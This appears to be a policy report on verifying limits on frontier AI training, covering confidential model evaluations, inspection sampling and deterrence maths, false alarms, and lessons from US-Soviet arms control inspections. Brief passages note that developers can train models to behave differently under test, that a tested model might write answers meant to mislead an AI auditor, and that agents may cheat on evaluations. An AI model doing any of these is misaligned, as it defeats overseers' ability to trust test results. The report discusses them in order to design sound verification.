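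Two trials with real secrets followed. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Both trials tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

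Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's engineers could not rebuild the model's software entirely from open components within the project, so some of the code was not inspected. AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that vouched for the software running on them. The protection therefore depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not conspiring against a user. An evaluator that works with Google may find this assumption reasonable, but a Chinese verifier testing an American model would not, because the provider and both chipmakers, Intel and Nvidia, are American.

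AVERI's staff received the model's answers, not just a short result, and graded them by hand outside the machine. A rival could use a large set of answers from an unreleased model for distillation, so a treaty version would have to do the grading inside the machine. The trial with AVERI used a single H100, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works. Trask and colleagues published no test scores, so the trials are evidence about confidentiality but not about Gemini's safety.

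Trask and colleagues say that the protection reduces computing performance by less than 5% and that legal agreements and code review now take up most of the effort. Code review would take much longer if the reviewers suspected each other of sabotage. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

Developers give access for testing voluntarily. Better technology would not change that, so a treaty would have to make access mandatory. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing a Financial Times story, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute, its partner in the first pilot, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

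### Software, people or another AI

A person or program has to judge the model's answers inside the sealed machine. The more freedom the judge has to follow up a suspicion, the harder it is for the prover to predict what information will leak.

| Auditor | Flexibility | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed software test | Low: finds only what its authors anticipated | The agreed result, which the prover can limit beforehand |
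| Human auditor | High: can pursue an odd answer or question the method | Anything the auditor remembers |
| AI auditor | Potentially high, and can read far more than a person | Little once the machine is erased, but its behaviour is hard to check in advance |

Fixed tests suit routine checks, and Harack and colleagues would bring in people mainly when software gives an ambiguous result or the verifier challenges a particular model. There is some precedent for human inspection, since Microsoft and Huawei have let governments read their source code in tightly controlled rooms. People are more useful for some materials than others. An auditor can follow the logic of a short plan but can hardly read a training set of many terabytes without the same tools that a fixed test would use.

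An auditor's memory can't be erased, so Harack and colleagues would let each auditor send out only one bit per judgment, perhaps with something as simple as a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. Afterwards, the auditor might agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case, auditors might have to live and work for years without outside communication. That sounds unworkable as a routine, and Harack and colleagues reserve it for disputes that could otherwise destroy an important agreement.

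An AI auditor could have some of a person's judgment, and its memory could be erased like a program's. Harack and colleagues allow the verifier to bring AI systems as testing tools but say little about how they would work. However, the prover cannot tell what an AI model will do by reading its code. A verifier could train its auditor to give a "fail" whenever it found a particular military secret, and the prover would see only an unexplained verdict. The model under test might also write answers designed to mislead the auditor. Using two AI auditors, one from each side, would make both tricks harder, but the states would need a rule for when the two disagree.

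### The precedent from nuclear disarmament

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. To confirm that a state is dismantling a warhead, they need to know that a sealed container holds one, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal the warhead's design. In 2007, Britain and Norway began work on an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation but shows inspectors only whether the container holds the declared item. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, describes the aim as a robust, simple and relatively inexpensive system, which inspectors would combine with other methods to follow each item through dismantlement.

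The UK-Norway Initiative was the first joint work on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without, according to NTI (2011). Norway could not receive weapons information without breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so both sides had to prevent its disclosure. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) therefore expected the host to manage the inspectors' access to buildings and components, and the inspectors to avoid learning anything that could help spread nuclear weapons.

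The barrier resembles a fixed software test with a one-bit result, and the lesson that carries over best is to have both sides develop the instrument. But a developer can train a model to behave differently under test, while a warhead's radiation doesn't change when an inspector is watching. The nuclear inspectors also had no secret of their own to protect, so they could show the host exactly what the device measured. A verifier that shows its questions to an AI developer can no longer rely on them. And there isn't always a definite answer to whether a model is dangerous, as there is to whether a container holds a warhead.

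The precedent is also less tested than it may appear. According to a UK government account, the two access exercises used fictitious states and an invented class of warhead. Britain and Norway are allies, yet five years after starting they still described their work as research into tools for possible future use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt in a separate exercise by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011. Rivals testing each other's AI models should expect misunderstandings between people to cause at least as much trouble as the machines.

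### What a test result can settle

If a model gives working instructions for a weapon during a test, the verifier knows it can produce them. A pass is much weaker evidence that a model lacks this ability. Harack and colleagues treat every test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep discovering new abilities for months after a release.

The benchmark behind the AVERI trial illustrates this. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 private questions per language. These are not a random sample of the dangerous requests that users make. Even if they were, and a model answered all of them safely, the true rate of harmful answers could, with 95% confidence, be as high as one in 4,000 (3 ÷ 12,000). A million such requests could then produce 250 harmful answers. In notes on an early version, MLCommons explains that experts wrote the questions to be clear-cut,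 and cautions that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness.

Models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, are even harder to test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has documented ways in which agents may cheat on evaluations and advises evaluators to look actively for cheating. To do that, an auditor needs a record of what the agent did at each step, which a pass-or-fail result leaves out. The auditor therefore has to work inside the sealed machine or do without that evidence. An agent in the sealed machine also cannot use the live internet, so testers have to build an imitation, and the model may be more capable with the real internet. Several models working together can also have abilities that none of them shows alone.

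A treaty can therefore require that a particular model take agreed tests and that the verifier receive the genuine results, and technology could eventually confirm both. It should not require that a model be "safe", because no available test can establish that. Baker and colleagues give an example of a workable rule, under which a developer whose model fails a test must address the risk and pass further tests before releasing it on a large scale. The illustrative state could accept the same condition for resuming its paused run, and agree to submit the model for testing again whenever either side developed a better test.

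## How much to inspect, and what to do with an ambiguous result

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre or rerun every job, so they check a sample. They can calculate how likely a sample of a given size is to reveal a violation. The governments still have to decide what likelihood is high enough, and what they will do when a result is ambiguous.

### How many sites to visit

Suppose a state has *N* declared sites, *d* of them break the rule, and inspectors visit *n* sites at random. If a visit always reveals a violation, the inspectors fail only when every visit happens to fall on an honest site. The probability of catching at least one offender is therefore

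*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of different ways to choose *n* sites from *N*.

The example state has 50 sites. Suppose its partners may make 18 visits a year, as many as the United States and Russia could each make under the New START nuclear treaty.

| Offending sites | Chance of detection if a visit always reveals the violation | If a visit reveals it half the time |
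|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 18% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 5 | 90% | 64% |
| 7 | 97% | 76% |

A forbidden 90-day run needs 129,000 chips, and an average site holds 20,000, so the state would have to use at least seven average sites. Eighteen visits would then be plenty. But if one unusually large site could hold the whole run, random visits would probably miss it, so inspectors should visit that site every year.

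The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, uses an approximate formula to work out how many items its inspectors need to check:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up.

Here *β* is the highest chance of a miss that the agency will accept, and *D* is the fewest items a cheat could falsify to divert a significant amount. With 50 sites and a 10% chance of a miss, the agency needs 15 visits if seven sites are in violation and 45 if only one is.

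The number of inspections needed depends much more on the share of sites that are in violation than on the total number of sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States use enough electricity to disguise a group of 16 H100 chips. To complete a run of 10^27 operations within two years, an evader would need about 1,300 such groups, and 267 random inspections a year would find at least one with 95% probability. If the evader hid its groups only at much larger sites, where they would be harder to notice, the number of inspections needed could rise to about 800 a year. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 groups, and catching one could take 24,000 to 40,000 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that American workplace-safety inspectors make. These estimates assume trustworthy data from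 the electricity grid, which a rival state would not normally have.

### When a visit misses the violation

An inspector can visit an offending site and miss the violation because the operator has moved the chips or switched them off, because the equipment looks like ordinary servers, or because the inspector makes a mistake. Parshall lists these possibilities but has no measurements of how often they would occur. If each visit to an offending site detects the violation half the time, the illustrative state's partners would need 37 visits instead of 18 for a 90% chance of catching five offenders.

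A state can also make each violation smaller by spreading the forbidden run over more sites. Split evenly over all 50, the run would use about 2,600 chips at each, or 13% of an average site's chips. Every visit would then reach an offending site, but the inspectors would have to notice a much smaller discrepancy. If they had a 10% chance of noticing it on each visit, 18 visits would still catch the state with 85% probability. But that assumes the chances are independent, and a disguise that fools the inspectors at one site will probably fool them at the others.

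Evidence may also disappear before the inspectors arrive. At 18 visits a year, only four or five fall within a 90-day run. If the run leaves no trace once it ends, the chance of catching a single offending site drops from 36% to between 8% and 10%. This is a strong reason to have the prover commit to its records as it goes, because an inspector can then check in December what a chip did in March.

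### How much work to rerun

Sampling is more powerful when inspectors check records of computation, because there are far more records than buildings. If they rerun 1% of all work segments and the prover has falsified 300, the chance that the sample includes at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If each segment covers 1,000 chip-days, the illustrative state's chips produce 90,000 segments in 90 days. Disguising a forbidden run as permitted work would require falsifying about 11,600 of them. Rerunning 22 random segments would catch this with 95% probability. A 1% sample would detect a much smaller falsification, but rerunning it at normal speed would occupy 10,000 trusted chips for all 90 days.

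These figures assume that a false segment always fails its rerun. Reruns also cannot detect whether a prover has overstated how long genuine jobs took, so inspectors need an independent estimate of each job's efficiency.

### How much detection deters cheating

A state may decide not to cheat even if it would probably escape detection. Let *G* be what it gains from an undetected violation and *L* what it loses if caught, both compared with keeping the agreement. If *p* is the probability of detection, cheating has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. The state does better by complying when this is negative, which means

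*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If a state would lose three times as much from being caught as it would gain from the violation, a detection probability just above 25% is enough to deter it. Eighteen visits that always detect a violation at the site visited would deter the illustrative state from using a single offending site, because the probability of detection would be 36%. If each visit detected a violation only half the time, that probability would fall to 18%, which is too low to deter it.

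Game theorists model these problems as inspection games, in which one player decides how to inspect and the other decides whether to cheat. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious work in the early 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes later applications of the theory to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

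*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple example from Munich's public transport. Paying the fare and dodging it cost a passenger the same on average when the chance of a ticket check equals the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, that is one passenger in twenty. But if everyone paid, the transport company would save money by dismissing its inspectors, and passengers would then stop paying. The stable outcome is therefore occasional checks and some fare dodging.

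A treaty can avoid that outcome by fixing the amount of inspection in advance. Avenhaus finds that an inspector who credibly announces a sufficient plan can induce full compliance. Governments should therefore write the number of checks into the agreement and fund them years in advance, so that inspections continue even after a long period without violations.

The deterrence condition can mislead governments. *G* is the gain as the cheating state sees it, and a government that expects advanced AI to bring decisive power may put it very high. If *G* were nine times *L*, deterrence would require a chance of detection above 90%. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that weak verification gives each state a reason to cheat first. *L* is just as uncertain, because it depends on what the other states would do. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge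 that their study does not specify what response would deter a violation.

A chance of detection high enough to deter most cheating may be too low to stop a state that tries it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example with illustrative payoffs, in which cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, an undetected breakout 3.2, and a detected one 1.0. The gain from cheating undetected (*G*) is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught (*L*) is 1.5, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter. But a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. When a single success could do lasting harm, the parties should aim for a chance of detection well above the deterrence threshold.

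### How large a violation, and how soon to find it

Nuclear inspectors set goals for how large a violation they should be able to detect and how quickly. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. The agency aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

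How quickly inspectors must act depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. It also distinguishes abrupt diversion from protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts that add up over time.

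For the illustrative agreement, the significant quantity is the 11.6 million chip-days that a run of 10^27 operations takes. The length of that run is the equivalent of the conversion time, and it depends on how many chips the state diverts. The run would take 90 days with 129,000 chips, but the state could finish it in 12 days if it stopped all other work and used all of its one million declared chips. An annual balance of chip-days could expose a protracted violation but would come far too late for an abrupt one, so the verifier also needs sensors or network records that it can check every few days.

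Late detection is worse for AI than for uranium in one respect, because inspectors who find a finished model cannot be sure that the state has no hidden copies. They can still recover diverted uranium if they find it before the state has built a weapon.

The time available to detect a secret programme may also shrink during an agreement. Gan models two countries that pause frontier AI development but continue to accumulate chips. At the start, a secret programme in the lagging country would take 12 months to catch up. Two years later it would take less than six, so the monitoring needed for deterrence would roughly double. After about 19 months, verification costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. The 19-month figure depends on invented payoffs, but the same pressure on verification would exist in any agreement that limits training without limiting the number of chips.

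Surprise inspections can deter violations with a smaller penalty than predictable ones. Avenhaus analysed a year with one interim inspection and a thorough one at the end, assuming that a violator's gain grows with the time it goes undetected. If the violator can see when the interim inspection happens, it can wait and start immediately afterwards. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed half the gain from a full year's violation, assuming perfect inspections and no false alarms. If the violator can't tell when the inspection happens, a penalty of 37% of that gain is enough.

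### False alarms

Inspectors will sometimes flag honest work. Suppose they make 200 independent checks a year, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm. In a year of perfect compliance, they should expect four false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. An agreement that treated every flag as a breach would probably collapse in its first year, even if both sides complied.

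Most flags may be false even when a real violation exists. If one of the 200 checks covers a violation and has a 90% chance of flagging it, the inspectors can expect 0.9 true flags and about four false ones. Each flag would have an 18% chance of being true.

Error rates can also be much higher in practice than in theory. Parshall tried a standard statistical threshold for detecting AI training from the power load of a distribution line. At one site, it should have raised false alarms in about 0.12 of 120 hours, but it raised them in 37 to 110 hours, depending on the settings, because the ordinary load varied more than the method assumed. Even one false alarm a day on each of the 200,000 such lines in the United States would produce six million a month. A verifier should measure a method's error rate on real sites before relying on it.

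Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more violations. Before running its statistical tests, the IAEA generally sets a low false-alarm probability, such as 1%. Another way to reduce false alarms is to repeat a check before treating the result as suspicious. If both checks must fail and their errors are independent, 200 checks produce a false alarm about once in 12 years, while the chance of catching a violation falls only from 90% to 81%. Repetition works well for random hardware faults, which Baker and colleagues would handle by redoing the computation. It does not help with a badly calibrated sensor, which will repeat the same wrong reading.

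False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. If an honest state faces a false accusation with probability *α* and each costs it *F*, the condition that Avenhaus derives becomes

*p* > (*G* + *αF*) ÷ (*G* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is three times *G*, as before, and the state loses as much from a false accusation as it could gain by cheating. If a false accusation is almost certain each year, the required detection probability rises from 25% to nearly 50%. The parties can keep *F* small by treating a flag as a reason to ask questions in private.

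### From a question to a shutdown

Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to an ambiguous finding. The table applies them to the illustrative state, whose accounts left 13 million chip-days unexplained, more than a forbidden run needs.

| Step | What happens | In the illustrative state |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The prover explains the discrepancy | Power records account for 7 million chip-days |
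| Focused investigation | The verifier samples more at the suspect sites and interviews more staff | Inspectors rerun 10% of the work there instead of 1% |
| More intrusive checks | Tests release more than a pass or fail, and more people see the records | The prover's own engineers examine the doubtful jobs, then the verifier's |
| Temporary shutdown | The prover switches off some or all of its chips while the investigation continues | One site with 20,000 chips closes for a week |

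Most cases should end at the first step. Baker and colleagues point to arms control, where permanent commissions of experts from both sides have helped resolve misunderstandings. A focused investigation is more burdensome for both sides, and that burden encourages the prover to keep careful records. Refusing to cooperate should count against the prover. The IAEA lists denial of access and tampering with its equipment among possible anomalies.

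At $2 an hour for an H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, shutting down 20,000 chips for a week costs $6.7 million, and shutting down all one million costs $336 million, not counting the harm to customers. A rival could also demand a shutdown just to slow the prover down. The agreement should therefore limit how long a shutdown can last and specify who must approve it. Even a justified shutdown stops only work on declared chips, and doesn't affect a hidden site or a model that the state has already trained.

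The steps must also take less time than a violation. If the prover had two weeks to answer the first question, it could finish a 12-day run before replying. Deadlines of a few days would be safer, and a sudden change across many sites could justify an immediate short pause.

A state might deliberately keep each discrepancy too small to justify a serious response. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to discourage this. For example, if the illustrative state failed to explain some number of chip-days this quarter, it could lose the use of the same number next quarter. That would hurt an honest state with poor records, but far less than an accusation of cheating would.

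### How a rival and a neutral auditor read the same result

Suppose a site is flagged by a check that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest work. That result is 45 times as likely if the site is cheating as if it is honest, but an observer's conclusion should also depend on how likely it thought cheating was beforehand. A rival that had put the chance at 20% should raise it to 92%, while a neutral auditor that had put it at 2% should raise it to 48%.

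The inspectors then repeat the check independently and find nothing wrong. The auditor's estimate drops to 9%, and the auditor would probably close the case, but the rival's estimate is still 53%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same two results, so further argument about the instrument will not settle their disagreement.

A rival state and a neutral auditor face different risks if they misjudge an ambiguous result. A rival that overlooks a violation may lose its lead or its security, so it has reason to act on weak evidence. It may also exaggerate a finding because it wants to leave the agreement, or play one down to protect a trade deal. A neutral auditor loses credibility if it accuses an innocent state, so it may wait too long for certainty.

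The rival's greater suspicion may be justified, because it may have intelligence the auditor has never seen. A neutral auditor can partly make up for this gap by comparing different kinds of evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings and outside information, including public sources and material from other governments. For the flagged site, an auditor could compare the job records with the power readings, chip deliveries and staff interviews. Agreement among them would be more convincing than another run of the same test.

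Governments can limit the dispute by deciding in advance how many repeat checks should follow a flag and what result closes the case. A rival that still has doubts could use one of its 18 visits to inspect the site, but could not treat the original flag as proof of a breach.

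## Inspection by the other party

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades about letting each other's officers inspect their military sites. They allowed these inspections from 1988 to 2020, with one short break, and Russia took the Soviet Union's place after 1991. Their treaties are the fullest record of how two rivals can inspect each other and of how such inspections fail.

### Three visits or seven

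In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to check suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

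The difference between the two numbers mattered little, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose instruments left 70 tremors unexplained in a year and one of them was a secret test. Seven random visits would have a 10% chance of reaching it, and three visits about 4%. Neither quota would have been much use unless the inspectors had intelligence about where to look, and with good enough intelligence three visits might have been plenty.

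Opponents of a ban could also keep raising the standard of proof. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique is real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and critics could choose the ones that made cheating look easier. Daley expects opponents of limits on training compute to argue the same way, presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

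Soviet objections to inspectors remained an obstacle for years. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in the early 1970s, they relied on satellites and other national technical means to verify compliance, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection in principle only in October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik.

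### How the INF inspections worked

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were, with coordinates and a diagram of each site, and promised to update the data every six months. The Soviet Union declared 133 facilities and the United States 31, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Inspectors began checking these declarations on 1 July 1988, a month after the treaty came into force. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five.

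The treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS publishes, sets out each stage of a visit. Each government proposed up to 200 of its own citizens as inspectors, and the other could reject any of them. A team of up to ten flew to an agreed airport in a city such as Moscow or San Francisco. The team could wait until it had landed to name the site it wanted to see, and the host then had nine hours to get the inspectors there. Escorts accompanied them throughout.

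The host examined the visitors' equipment at the airport to make sure it could do only what the inspection required. Between visits the equipment stayed in tamper-proof containers, in a store that opened only when both sides were present. Inspectors could use measuring tapes, scales and radiation detectors, but only the escorts could take photographs. They used the visitors' camera, which produced two instant prints of each photograph, one for each side.

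At the site, inspectors could watch the exits and search departing vehicles. They could enter only buildings and containers large enough to hold a banned item, and could examine a missile only from the outside. These limits kept them from seeing much that was unrelated to the treaty. A visit lasted up to 24 hours, or 32 if the escort agreed to an extension.

If something looked wrong, the inspectors asked the escort to explain it. If the explanation did not satisfy them, the host photographed the object, and the question went into a report that both sides signed. The host could add its own comments to the report. Disputes not resolved during the visit went to a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, which met 26 times in 13 years. Much of its work was practical, and the parties amended their agreed procedures 16 times.

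Two factories needed permanent supervision. The Votkinsk plant in Russia had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled a permitted one with an outwardly similar stage. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a former missile factory at Magna, Utah. They weighed and measured outgoing vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and could look inside a missile container eight times a year.

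By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, after 851 American visits and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors, but the ban had no end date. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how the United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. By then neither side had the right to inspect the other's sites under the treaty. The old inspection rules might not have helped, since they covered declared sites and a state can build a new missile somewhere else.

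### START and New START

Two later treaties applied the same method to long-range nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | Short-notice visits a year, each side | Resident inspectors | How inspections ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF, in force 1988 | 20, then 15, then 10 | Up to 30 at one factory in each country | On schedule in May 2001 |
| START I, in force 1994 | 28 | At agreed missile factories | The treaty expired in December 2009 |
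| New START, in force 2011 | 18 | None | Both sides paused visits in March 2020 and never resumed them; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

New START allowed fewer visits than START I, 18 instead of 28, but more visits per site, because the number of sites had also fallen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 70 sites in four former Soviet republics under START I and 35 in Russia under New START, which gives 0.40 visits per site under the old treaty and 0.51 under the new one. Supporters claimed almost twice as many visits per site as under START I, because ten of the 18 visits each collected information that had previously required two. Counted that way, New START allowed the equivalent of 28 visits to half as many sites. An AI agreement should likewise set its quota by what a visit can establish and how many sites the visits have to cover.

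New START worked smoothly for nine years. The two sides made 328 visits, close to the maximum allowed, and exchanged about 25,000 notifications of movements and changes in their forces. In March 2020 they paused visits because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that its own inspectors lacked equal access. Russia then called off a November meeting of the treaty's joint commission and blamed American conduct over the war in Ukraine, the Arms Control Association reported.

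In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START but said it would respect the treaty's limits on weapons. It stopped sending the required notifications, and the United States withheld its own data in response. The State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty at the end of 2024.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, with no successor. Russia had offered to keep its main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

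### Why the treaties protected spy satellites

Both sides needed satellites to check the declarations and to choose which sites to visit. A government that blinded the other's satellites or hid its missiles under false roofs could defeat the inspections without turning an inspector away. The INF Treaty forbade each party to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, or to use concealment that impeded verification. It still allowed normal practices at missile bases, such as sheltering missiles from the weather.

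Through these clauses, both sides accepted a practice that each had resented. The clauses also made hostile acts easier to interpret. Without such a rule, a state that jammed a satellite could claim to be protecting legitimate secrets, but under the treaty the jamming was a breach. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral agreements.

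The INF Treaty went further for certain bases that housed longer-range mobile missiles. Up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to display the missiles to its satellites. The host had six hours to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and move the missiles into view, and had to leave them there until twelve hours after the request.

Scher and colleagues borrow the rule against interference for their draft AI agreement and add challenge inspections. Negotiators would have to decide what counts as concealment, because every data centre has a roof and many have plain walls for ordinary commercial reasons. A workable rule might ban jamming and disguised cooling equipment but not regulate the building itself. States could also copy the satellite display. On request, the host would switch off a declared hall for an hour while the other side watched its heat output fall. This would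 test whether the hall's declared size was plausible, but it would not show what the chips had been computing.

### The same procedure at a data centre

Most of the INF procedure could carry over to AI with different equipment.

| Stage | INF Treaty | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Missiles, launchers and site diagrams | Chips by identity number and hall, cabling plans, and hashes of work records |
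| Visitors | Up to ten people the host had approved | The same, including chip and network engineers |
| Notice | Site named after landing, arrival within nine hours | The same for counting chips; work records committed in advance |
| Devices | Tapes, scales, radiation detectors | Chip readers, power probes, and seals for taps and cameras |
| What leaves the site | Signed report and duplicate photographs | Signed report with chip counts and pass-or-fail results |

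The visitors could check the chip count quickly by sampling. An average site in the illustrative state holds 20,000 chips. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, checking 59 random positions would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one gap, and ten people could easily do that in a day. They could also look for unlisted halls and check that nobody had tampered with the network taps.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Inspectors therefore protect the instruments used to check the computation.

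Short notice helps inspectors catch some violations more than others. Removing 20,000 chips (about 2,500 servers) within nine hours would be difficult to hide. But stopping a forbidden training run takes seconds, so a visit can expose it only through records the site has already committed to.

The INF rule about large spaces could not be applied directly to AI chips, because a chip fits in a cupboard. Negotiators could use electrical capacity instead, and exempt rooms with a supply below 100 kilowatts unless a site had many such rooms. This would keep inspectors out of offices and most small laboratories.

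Controlling what the visitors carry out is harder than it was with missiles, because a drive that fits in a pocket can hold an entire model. The host would want to keep the visitors' electronics on site permanently or erase them before the visitors leave, and the visitors would want proof that the host had not altered the devices. The visitors could bring several identical devices and let the host choose which to dismantle and which to use, so that neither side would have to trust the other's word about what was inside.

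Resident inspectors could guard against chips being moved in or out between visits. Posting 30 at each of the illustrative state's 50 sites would put 1,500 foreign inspectors in the country, so the verifier would probably reserve them for the few largest sites and watch the rest with cameras. Scher and Thiergart rate joint monitoring of data-centre entrances as highly feasible within two years. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them, although foreign inspectors would be more likely to install their own cameras. Scher and Thiergart advise pointing these cameras at the chips to show whether any have been added, removed or modified.

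### The case for letting a rival inspect

The argument for bilateral inspection is that the state that would suffer most from a secret training run has the strongest reason to find it, and will pay for good inspectors even when budgets are tight. For example, the United States established its On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988, five weeks after signing the INF Treaty and four months before the Senate approved it.

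A major power can also use its own intelligence to guide its inspectors. If intelligence narrows the illustrative state's 50 sites to 20 that include a single offending site, 18 visits have a 90% chance of reaching it, instead of 36%. But the host can infer something about what the inspectors know from the sites they choose. Inspectors can make this harder by using part of their quota for random visits, though this makes the search somewhat less effective.

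Two governments can start inspecting each other without creating an international organisation. American inspectors reached their first Soviet missile base less than seven months after the two countries signed the INF Treaty, but that speed depended on years of bargaining, which had begun in 1981. An AI agreement would also need instruments that do not yet exist in a trusted form, so its inspectors could count chips long before they could check most computations.

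The last premise is that inspections are reciprocal, so a host that delays or harasses inspectors can expect the same treatment for its own inspectors on their next visit abroad. Rose Gottemoeller, who ran arms control at the State Department, told reporters that the Americans would announce an inspection about a day after the Russians announced one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Equal quotas can still give unequal coverage. Under the INF Treaty, twenty visits a year amounted to 65% of the facilities the United States had declared but only 15% of the Soviet ones.

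The record of arms control inspections gives this argument considerable support. Baker found no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START I or New START, and reports that they caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted. Undiscovered violations would not appear in that record. The inspectors also had an easier task than AI inspectors would, since they were counting large objects that took years to build.

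### The case against it, and the replies

An inspection lets a rival's officers legally enter some of the host country's most valuable buildings, where they could memorise layouts, recruit an engineer or plant a device that damages the chips. Under the missile treaties, states managed similar risks with escorts, equipment checks and limits on what inspectors could touch, and the Pentagon set up a programme to help sites protect secrets unrelated to a treaty. At a data centre, the host's technicians could handle the machines while the inspectors watched. Baker argues that states accepted inspectors near sensitive weapons and could accept them near AI chips if the checking tools protected the data.

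Lawfare makes a related argument for using cryptography to keep the data private. Amodo proposes that the parties check only a narrow set of claims and withhold model weights, data and details of their infrastructure.

Daley's objection to these replies is that even narrow results add up. A series of reports on total chip use could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A rival can store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley would therefore require designers to measure what each method leaks under repeated use and to limit how long the verifier keeps the results. Researchers have tested ways of minimising disclosure on six limited tasks, but these tests fall far short of a full inspection system facing a hostile state. Sabotage is easier to prevent, because the host can stop foreigners from handling its equipment,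 but the gradual loss of secrets remains a serious objection.

Outsiders may dismiss a rival's findings as partisan, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss. The INF reports partly addressed this problem because the host signed the same measurements and photographs as the visitors, and could then dispute only their interpretation. The 9M729 dispute shows the limits of this approach. The American case rested largely on intelligence, with no jointly signed inspection report to support it, so other governments had to decide how far to trust Washington.

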